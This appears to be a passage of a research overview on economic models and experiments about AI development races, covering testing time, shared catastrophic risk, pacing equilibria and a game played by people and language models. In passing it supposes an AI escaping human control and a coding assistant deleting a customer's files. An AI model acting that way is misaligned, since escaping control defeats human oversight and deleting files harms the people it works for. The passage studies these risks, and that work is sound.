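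The formula also assumes that testing starts when training ends, but the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes evaluations as integral to a model's entire lifecycle. One of Anthropic's system cards covers how the company monitored the model's behaviour during training and assessed its alignment before using it internally.

If a tied firm has already done two weeks' worth of testing when training ends, it needs only 1.2 more weeks to reach the same level of safety. Another reason to test early is METR's argument, cited in *The Conscience Fallacy*, that tests shortly before public release are inadequate because some of the risk arises during development and internal use.

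Testing can also continue after release. In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, a software company that can profitably pay outside hackers to report faults releases its product earlier than it otherwise would. They also describe a 2012 study by Jiang and colleagues in which testing after launch lets a firm release sooner, with more bugs, but still have fewer failures over the product's lifetime.

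In the formula, quick repairs lower L, so the firm tests less before release. That is reasonable if the firm can fix a fault before it does much damage. Quick repairs are a weak reason to test less if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

A real firm doesn't know L when it starts testing. In 1988, Dalal and Mallows worked out when to stop if testers must learn about the number of bugs from those they find. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) applies their rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs. If a day of delay costs as much as the firm saves by catching five bugs before release, the firm should stop after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and about 261 left. If a day of delay costs only as much as the firm saves by catching one bug, the rule implies about 166 days of testing,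 with about 52 bugs left.

How long a firm tests therefore depends partly on what its testers find. A developer may delay a release because the model turned out badly, or finish testing early because it turned out well, even though its rivals are no closer than before. The predictions are about averages over many releases, so two releases are too few to test them.

### When customers pay for safety

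Safety can also help a firm compete. Many people pay extra for safer cars and baby products, and manufacturers advertise how safe these products are. If buyers of AI also care enough about safety, stronger competition could make developers test longer.

This objection affects the formula mainly through L, since a developer loses more from a bad release if its customers can easily switch to a rival. Customers who would rather wait for a well-tested model also lower δ, because the developer loses less by being late. Competition lengthens testing whenever it raises L by a larger percentage than it raises δG. In the example, a price war raises a tied firm's G by 32 per cent. If it also raises L by more than 32 per cent and δ stays the same, the firm tests for longer than before.

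*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that buy access to an AI from a single provider and bear the cost of the AI's mistakes. Competition leads the businesses to invest more in making the AI safe than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because its safety work benefits all its customers, but its fees recover only part of that benefit.

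Competition between the businesses can also reduce total safety investment, because it lowers the profits that pay for it. Fines for accidents increase that investment. The main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether competition between AI developers would lengthen testing. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Dafoe accepted that competition encourages safety when safety helps a competitor win, but he was concerned about the part of safety that doesn't improve performance. He added that more intense competition can lead people to take more risk even if only they would be harmed. The same happens in the formula, where the firm bears all of L and still tests less when G rises.

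How much customers help therefore depends on who would be harmed. A company will notice if its coding assistant deletes files, and it can switch suppliers. It has much less reason to switch if the same model gives a stranger useful help with a biological weapon. Competition for customers could lead a developer to spend more time testing reliability and less testing for dangerous abilities, without changing the total testing time.

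## What do models of AI races add when a failure would harm every developer?

The testing formula counts only the failures that a developer causes itself. But if a rival's AI escaped human control or helped someone start an epidemic, the developer would suffer along with everyone else. Models of AI races therefore include a shared disaster risk, which is the risk that one developer's failure would harm every developer.

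A shared risk can make even a careful developer hurry. Suppose that only the first release matters and that every developer would lose 10 units in a disaster. The careful developer's product has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and its less careful rival's has a 30 per cent chance. The careful developer's expected loss from a disaster is therefore 1 unit if it releases first and 3 units if its rival does. Being beaten adds 2 units to that expected loss, on top of any lost sales.

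In the models below, competitors choose a level of safety, a speed or a way to divide their resources. None of the models has a testing window, so comparing them with the five predictions means treating less safety as less testing.

### One race, one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models build on it.

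Each team has a capability, which is a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. The enmity e runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

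Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second-best team by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower won't try to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses:

s = Δ/e

If the leading team is ahead by more than e, it can choose complete safety. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8 and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80 per cent, and if the teams are tied, they take no precautions.

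Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also derived that in a close race of this kind, the follower's safety is the leader's multiplied by 1 − e, so with e = 0.5 the follower is half as careful. The follower always loses, so its carelessness does no direct harm, but the threat of being overtaken keeps the leader from being more careful.

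The main model in that 2024 journal paper has two states instead of several teams. It also adds luck, so the state with better performance, meaning capability minus safety, is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on a number called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning.

When luck affects who wins, both states are usually more careful, because cutting safety no longer guarantees victory. Close races are still dangerous. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, where both states knew each other's capability, the winner was least safe when the two were equally capable.

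These results assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a case where the loser's precautions matter, as they would if both states ran risky tests during the race. When each state's precautions make up half of the overall safety, both become less careful, because each gives up as much as before to be cautious but controls only half of the risk. With an enmity of 0.9, and when neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses 45 per cent less safety than when only the winner's precautions count.

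### When a follower gambles

A follower can itself cause the disaster if it has some chance of winning from behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state may move up one level by chance. At the top level, deployment is safe and certain to work. At the second level, a state can deploy either its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better.

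The first state to deploy successfully wins and gets 0. The loser gets −e, where e is again enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1. A state at the lowest level has only one version, which it barely understands. If it catches up to the second level, it can get the same performance with less risk.

A follower that is certain to lose if it waits may prefer to gamble by deploying now. Suppose deploying gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of losing anyway. Deploying is then the better choice if its enmity is above 0.25. A weaker follower, with a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, would gamble only if its enmity were above 0.67.

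In the full model, Stafford and colleagues find the same interaction between enmity and strength. A follower that is both hostile and fairly capable gambles while it is behind, so the overall risk falls if it catches up. A weak or less hostile follower holds back until it catches up. Both states then deploy the safer version, so the risk rises. If enmity is low enough, neither state deploys until it has fully mastered the technology. These comparisons use the safest equilibrium in each case, so a real race could turn out worse.

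The follower's gambling does not depend on a shared disaster risk, since Stafford and colleagues get the same results when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Sharing the risk adds a reason for the leader to take chances, because winning quickly can end the race before the follower gambles.

Making the technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of doing so is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the follower waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and tied states choose the weaker version. Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent therefore makes a disaster more likely.

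### When a leader waits

The races described so far end with a single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, two firms keep earning profits until a disaster, and each can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed.

Safety research and society's preparations also advance, at a steady pace slower than the firms' full speed. The safety threshold is the highest capability they can cope with at a given moment. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate may rise with the distance above the threshold. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls more slowly with its rival's, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

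Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, a follower goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but if waiting is worthwhile, it then pauses until the follower or the threshold catches up. Tied firms that reach the threshold move forward with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause, and if they are far above it, they race because the wait would be too long.

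Suppose each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by 2, each unit of its rival's lowers it by 1, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. If two tied firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If they both keep to the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and there is no danger. Each gives up 0.5 of growth, so pacing is better for both if racing would bring a hazard rate above 0.5.

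A firm that slows down alone loses more, because its rival keeps advancing. It gives up growth at a rate of 1. The two figures divide the possible hazard rates into three regions:

- Below 0.5, the firms race, and joint pacing can't last.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader would gain from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slowed.

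If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. In their example from the middle region, the hazard rate is 0.9 and a leader on the threshold faces a follower slightly behind. If the follower will pace once it draws level, the leader slows down. If the follower will race forever, the leader keeps racing, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 to it, only 1.5 per cent more than the 0.3396 from slowing down and then racing again.

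Pacing is easier when the threshold moves faster, because firms give up less growth by staying at it. When the threshold moves at nine-tenths of full speed, the boundaries between the regions fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A higher hazard also favours pacing, because a disaster would end the profits the firms are competing for.

In this model, only the most capable AI creates risk, so the leader is the one that pauses. A follower can race without adding danger until it catches up. That would not be true if the follower's less capable AI had much weaker safeguards.

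### What firms know about each other

Pacing works only if firms can see whether their rivals are keeping to it. Fudenberg and Koh also examine the case where a firm's new capability stays hidden and earns nothing until the firm deploys the model after a fixed lag. A firm can then build a lead before its rival finds out that it is racing. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

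The maximum lag depends on the hazard rate. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a maximum of 0.09 units of time for a constant hazard rate of 0.6, and 0.61 for a rate of 0.9. An outside evaluator who tracked each firm's internal progress would shorten the lag.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a harsher version two months earlier. A firm that stops can never restart, and the risk comes only from developing AI, not from having it. When each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop if the hazard eventually outweighs the extra profit from continuing. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that believed its rival had already stopped.

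When firms are very slow to notice that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Faster detection rules that out, but each firm still wants its rival to stop first. A firm may also fear that its rival is the kind that never stops. If both firms think this is likely, they race to disaster in every equilibrium, but two rational firms will almost certainly stop if they think it is very unlikely.

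At intermediate levels of trust, greater transparency can at first do harm. If a firm will learn fairly soon that its rival has stopped, it loses little by continuing until it has confirmation, so an equilibrium in which both stop early can break down. That equilibrium becomes possible again once firms can detect very quickly that a rival has stopped.

Armstrong and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion about information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1:

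| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a team takes large risks if its capability is low, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous whenever the second-best team is close behind, even if both are strong. But public information can be safer when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is narrow.

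Luck changes this result too. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than keeping them secret, unless the race is very decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In their example, secrecy becomes safer once decisiveness passes 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and close rivals have less reason to cut safety when the race is less decisive. Their historical example is the American missile programme of the late 1950s, which expanded quickly because the air force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

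The papers deal partly with different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what their rivals are doing and can adjust. An evaluator could make a close race worse by telling each developer only how good the others' unreleased models are, but could help sustain a pause by confirming that the others have slowed down.

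### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster developers would go if they raced than if they followed a common rule. In the model, three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that outperforms human scientists in every field.

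A disaster at any lab destroys the future value of all three labs. If they survive, each lab has some value, and one also wins a prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5, but arriving first doesn't guarantee it.

Racing labs spend half their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If a rule sets the same share for every lab, the best share for the three labs together is 0.06 per cent. They then finish in 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of disaster.

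The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and makes the contest for the prize just strong enough for racing labs to choose a research share of 50 per cent. The 69 months is calculated, but it depends on these assumptions and others, such as computing power doubling every six months. The calculation can't show that real labs race this fast, only how strong the contest would have to be for them to do so.

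Racing differs from the common rule because a lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard that the common rule counts, and because it hopes to win the prize. Gan measures both effects by how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay. Hazard here is the monthly rate added up over the whole race, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

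Under the common rule, a month of testing is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.0025, just enough to offset the delay in profits. If a developer counts only a third of the hazard, the required reduction triples to 0.0075. Competition for the prize raises it to 0.083.

The share of the danger attributed to each force depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs instead start by counting all of the hazard from their own research, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap.

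The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs a third as much reward to justify the same speed, so the prize has three times the effect. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap if full-speed racing carries a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If that chance were 25 per cent, the contest would account for 44 per cent.

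Gan also tests some partial remedies. If one lab alone cuts its research to the share set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of disaster falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the full rule achieves. If every lab must raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance falls to 54 per cent, but the labs increase their research share to 75 per cent.

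If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by a common rule. In the one-step ladder model, easy imitation has a similar but weaker effect. In practice, labs would publish with some delay and could keep some of their work private.

### The number of rivals

The ladder model always has two firms, so it can't show what happens when a third enters. In most of the AI-race models, adding rivals increases the danger. In Gan's model, two labs spend 11 per cent of their computing power on research, and the chance of disaster is 53 per cent. With three labs, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. With four or five, the labs spend all the computing power they don't have to reserve for safety on research, and the chance is 81 per cent.

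Each new lab in that calculation brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed amount of resources among all the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. The first firm to reach AGI gets the prize, but its AI may cause a disaster. When more firms share the same resources, total spending shifts from safety to speed, and the winning firm's AI is more likely to cause a disaster.

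Firms race once there are more than a critical number of them, even though winning has a negative expected value. For example, the winner might have a 50% chance of causing a disaster that gives every firm a payoff of −3, and otherwise earn 1. Winning is then worth −1 on average, while losing is worth −1.5, because a rival's AI is just as dangerous and the loser gets no prize. Each firm would therefore rather win than lose, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

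Dziuda gave the same reason in an article by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026). A firm that stays out would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it might as well take part and hope to win. According to the article, if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. Extra resources always bring the AI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer.

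Making the disaster bigger does not stop this race. If each firm's loss from it were 10 instead of 3, winning the race would be worth −4.5 and losing it −5, so a firm would still be 0.5 better off winning. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a larger possible catastrophe even expands the "suicide region", the paper's term for the range of conditions in which competitors deploy as quickly as possible despite an expected loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a greater hazard encourages restraint instead, because a leader that pauses can lower its own risk while its rival is still behind.

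Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, earlier found that competition can be most dangerous with two rivals. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions, and the player that most wants to win determines how loose they are.

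In Polborn's model, each player has less reason to loosen its restrictions when there are more players, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins. This result holds when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. If the prize is larger than that loss, the same formula implies that three players are more reckless than two.

Armstrong and colleagues found another exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than cutting safety does, extra teams make a weak and reckless team less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and capability ranging from 0 to 6, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

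### Comparison with the five predictions

The ladder model predicts that developers test less as the gap between them closes. The AI-race models disagree about whether a closer race is more dangerous:

| Model | Risk as the gap closes | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Rises | A close follower can overtake by cutting safety slightly more than the leader |
| Stafford and colleagues, weak or less hostile follower | Rises | The follower has too little to gain from deploying while it is behind |
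| Stafford and colleagues, capable and hostile follower | Falls | The follower can win from behind, but only by taking a large risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh, racing | Stays the same | Both firms go at full speed, and only the leader's capability creates risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | Falls to zero once both firms are at the safety threshold | Each firm sees the other slow down and expects it to race again if the agreement breaks |

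The labs in Gan's model start from the same position, and the players in Polborn's differ only in how much they want to win, so neither model tests the prediction about the gap.

In the ladder model, one firm's extra testing doesn't affect how long its rival tests, so being close to a rival always adds pressure. In the pacing equilibrium, a tied firm that slows down keeps its rival slow too. If two tied developers both took their time, that would therefore be evidence against the ladder model, but it would be consistent with pacing if each could see what the other was doing.

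In the ladder model, a follower that can only catch up with the leader tests longer than a tied firm, and one with an unusual chance to take the lead tests least. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a weak follower likewise waits, and a capable and hostile follower takes a risk that it would not take in a tie. They get the same results when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, so the agreement between the models does not depend on shared disaster risk.

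In Armstrong's race, tied teams take the most risk even though followers can overtake. A given cut in safety adds a fixed amount of performance, so a tied team can win with a tiny cut, while a follower must first make up the whole gap. In the ladder model, skipping a week of tests brings any firm's release forward by a week, so the firm with the most to gain from the release skips the most.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the pacing follower hurries even though it can only catch up with the leader. It has no reason to be careful while it is behind, because its AI can't cause a disaster. In ladder models, by contrast, firms always bear the losses from their own bad releases, even when they are behind.

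In the ladder model, a developer tests for less time when a rival is about to release. If a disaster would harm both developers, a leader that expects the follower to gamble has even more reason to move first. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader instead waits for its rival to arrive.

Shared disaster risk matters most for the prediction that developers test longer when they have more to lose. The prediction holds for losses from fines, lawsuits and a damaged reputation, which mainly hurt whoever caused the failure. In the example with an even chance of disaster, if the firm responsible also had to pay a fine of 2 and had the money to do so, winning would be worth −2 and losing still −1.5, so a firm would prefer not to win. Adding 2 to the damage that every firm suffers, instead of imposing the fine, would leave the incentive to race unchanged.

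## Do players in race experiments take more risks when they fall behind?

Results from an online game that resembles an AI race suggest that people may take more risks when they fall behind, but the evidence is weak. Players reacted more clearly to their rival's latest move. Older experiments measured how much players spent on research, and one of them assigned positions at random. Researchers cannot put a real AI developer a step behind its rival to see whether it tests less, but in an experiment they can set the rules of a race and record each player's position and choices.

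### A game with a faster, riskier option

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

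A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

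The table shows the points a player could expect from a nine-round race, the average length, if each player made the same choice in every round.

| Cap on setback risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Under the two higher caps, a player limited to these strategies does best by matching the rival. But players could also mix their choices. For example, under the 90 per cent cap, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival that always chooses Safe wins by half a step with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and can expect 99 points.

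A player can even earn more by staying behind. A player who starts with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival finishes half a step back and keeps about 17 points, because losers never suffer setbacks. Under the 90 per cent cap, matching that rival from the start would lead to a tie and only 7 points on average.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before they collected any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to affect how often the player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time under both caps, and the gamble a player picked did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

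The researchers then added the 10 per cent cap, under which players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference is statistically significant, but the cap may not be the only reason for it. They ran this version later, and 69 per cent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of those under the 60 per cent cap. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the cap had no significant effect.

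### What players reacted to

Neither prediction held, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate how the chance of an Unsafe choice depended on what had happened so far.

The coefficients in these regressions describe changes in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 and a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3. A coefficient of b multiplies the odds by e^b.

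Players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival were more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had done so in the previous round. The coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.83 times as high. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a 65 per cent chance after an Unsafe one.

Each step of lead multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.74 (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43 per cent chance when one step ahead and 57 per cent when one step behind. Building a one-step lead takes two rounds of Unsafe play against a Safe rival.

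However, that estimate applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Adding the other coefficients from the same regression gives the effect of a lead after each possible round:

| Previous round | Coefficient per step of lead | Chance of Unsafe one step ahead, if 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
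| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if they had just played Safe, and more often if they had just played Unsafe. Overall, players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time, so most decisions followed a round in which at least one player had chosen it. In a simpler regression that gives a lead the same effect after every kind of round, the coefficient on a lead is slightly positive (0.065) and not significant.

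The result for position is fragile in other ways too. It is one of ten main coefficients in a regression that the researchers had not planned, so a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence. The coefficient also shrinks to −0.238 (p = 0.113) without a control for the player's first-round choice.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a different regression that lets the general level of Unsafe play differ between pairs of players. Its estimate for the effect of a lead after mutual Safe play is −0.286 (p = 0.064). The effect of a rival's Unsafe move is also weaker, at 0.282 (p = 0.057).

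### Why winners chose Unsafe more often

Both players move at least one step a round, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step. Whoever is ahead, including the eventual winner, must therefore have chosen Unsafe more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. In a ten-round race, that is 1.6 extra Unsafe choices and a winning margin of 0.8 steps.

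The effect of position is hard to measure because people inclined to choose Unsafe tend to get ahead and then keep choosing it, which can hide any tendency for a lead to make players more cautious. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this bias, which may be why the estimate is stronger with the control. If so, the true effect could be even larger.

Retaliation could cause an error in the opposite direction. A player who is behind has, by definition, a rival who has chosen Unsafe more often. If players remember and punish moves from several rounds ago, they will choose Unsafe more often when they are behind, even if they don't care about their position. The regression controls only for the rival's last move, so it cannot separate fear of falling behind from retaliation for earlier moves.

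### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Four are small, cheap versions with names such as "nano" and "Flash-Lite". Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself.

In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People averaged 56 per cent, but they differed from one another much more than copies of most models did. The researchers identified eleven typical patterns of play, and people showed all of them, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

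The models also reacted to different things. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the setback risk was low and almost never when it was high, while GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the cap. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each group's decisions to see which facts best predicted an Unsafe choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. The gap between the players accounted for 14 per cent for people, 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 44 per cent for GPT-5-nano.

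The researchers studied the effect of position by running races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. In some races, the prompt described how much risk the company's executive liked to take. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe.

| Model | Executive in the prompt | Leading or tied for the lead | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | No description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
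| GPT-5-nano | Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano | Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano | Risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | No description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind if it was given no description, but more when it was ahead if it was given the description of a risk-seeking executive. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurs because any copy that happens to choose Unsafe more often moves to the front. That effect should also have made leaders look riskier in the races without a description, so the opposite result there is harder to dismiss. However, only 175 of the 2,700 decisions in those races came from last place.

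The description of the executive affected play far more than position in the race did. Depending on the description, GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost never or almost always, whatever its position.

It is also unclear how well the models kept track of the race. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly reconstructed the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. If a model often gets the state of the race wrong, its choices from last place may not be a response to being last.

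### An experiment that assigned positions at random

The ladder model's predictions about testing depend on what each firm stands to gain from the next step, which also determines how hard the firm works to reach it. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues tested the model's predictions about effort in an experiment with players in Zurich, most of them students, reported in a 2014 working paper and a 2018 journal article.

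Two players formed an industry. In each period, a leader earned 200 points and a follower earned nothing. Tied players earned 100 points each with no competition and nothing with fierce competition. One player at a time could buy a chance of moving up a step. A 20 per cent chance cost 24 points and a 40 per cent chance cost 96. A follower received a further 30 percentage points for free, to represent copying.

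Before each game, all 86 players stated how much they would invest if they started tied and if they started behind. The computer then picked the starting position at random. The main comparison uses only these opening decisions, so, unlike in the AI-race game, players' earlier choices could not have affected their positions.

The table gives the approximate chance of success that players bought, worked out from the changes the paper reports. It leaves out the follower's free 30 points. A long game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each period, and a short game had an 80 per cent chance.

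| Game | Position | No competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Tied | 28% | 38% |
| Long | Follower | 30% | 24% |
| Short | Tied | 21% | 27% |
| Short | Follower | 26% | 15% |

Fierce competition made tied players invest more (the escape-competition effect) and followers invest less (the discouragement effect). Followers cut their investment by about 20 per cent in the long game and 42 per cent in the short one. The model predicts this difference because a follower in a short game has little time to take the lead after catching up.

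The results fit the model less well when tied players are compared with followers. In the one-step model, tied firms work harder than followers at every level of competition, but tied players in the experiment did so only when competition was fierce. Without competition, followers invested at least as much as tied players.

If investment measures what a player stands to gain, the testing formula converts these changes into testing time. At k = 0.5, the long-game results imply that fierce competition would shorten a tied firm's testing by 0.6 weeks and lengthen a follower's by 0.4 weeks, close to the changes in the earlier price-war example. But the Zurich experiment did not include testing, so the link from investment to testing remains theoretical.

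In another experiment, 118 people played in pairs for 50 periods and could get more than one step apart. Fiercer competition made ties rarer and raised the highest level a pair reached, which averaged 11.7 steps without competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with the fiercest competition. Innovation rose with each increase in competition, whereas on an inverted U it would have fallen when competition was fiercest.

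Followers one step behind invested more under fierce competition in the early periods and less in the late ones. This fits the idea that the hope of a future lead can outweigh discouragement when enough time remains. But positions were random only at the start, so other differences between the players could also explain this result.

### Races with a finish line

Experiments with patent races, which end when somebody wins, give the theory mixed support. In *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader invests more than the follower and both invest more as the gap narrows. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted. Tied players did invest more near the end, but Zizzo noted that this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more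 as a race progresses.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a clearer ranking of effort in 470 races among 94 people. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and the first to reach 16 points won. If both made an effort, each gained an extra point from the other's research. In races that started far from the finish, tied players averaged an effort of 1.65, leaders 1.47 and players who were behind 0.84.

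In theory, a follower two or more points behind should give up. Many followers kept going, even though players who started with a lead won about 95 per cent of the time. The followers seem to have learned from this. In the half of the sessions that moved from short races to long ones, their average effort fell from 0.97 to 0.59. In the sessions with the opposite order, it fell from 1.10 to 0.95.

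Falling behind made people spend less in the patent races, but it may have made them take more risks in the AI-race game. These results are compatible because the costs differ. A follower in a patent race pays for its effort even if it never catches up, whereas an Unsafe choice in the AI-race game earns more right away and its risk matters only to a player who wins or ties. A real AI developer would usually be harmed by a bad release even if it stayed behind, so followers are probably more tempted to take risks in the game than in real AI development.

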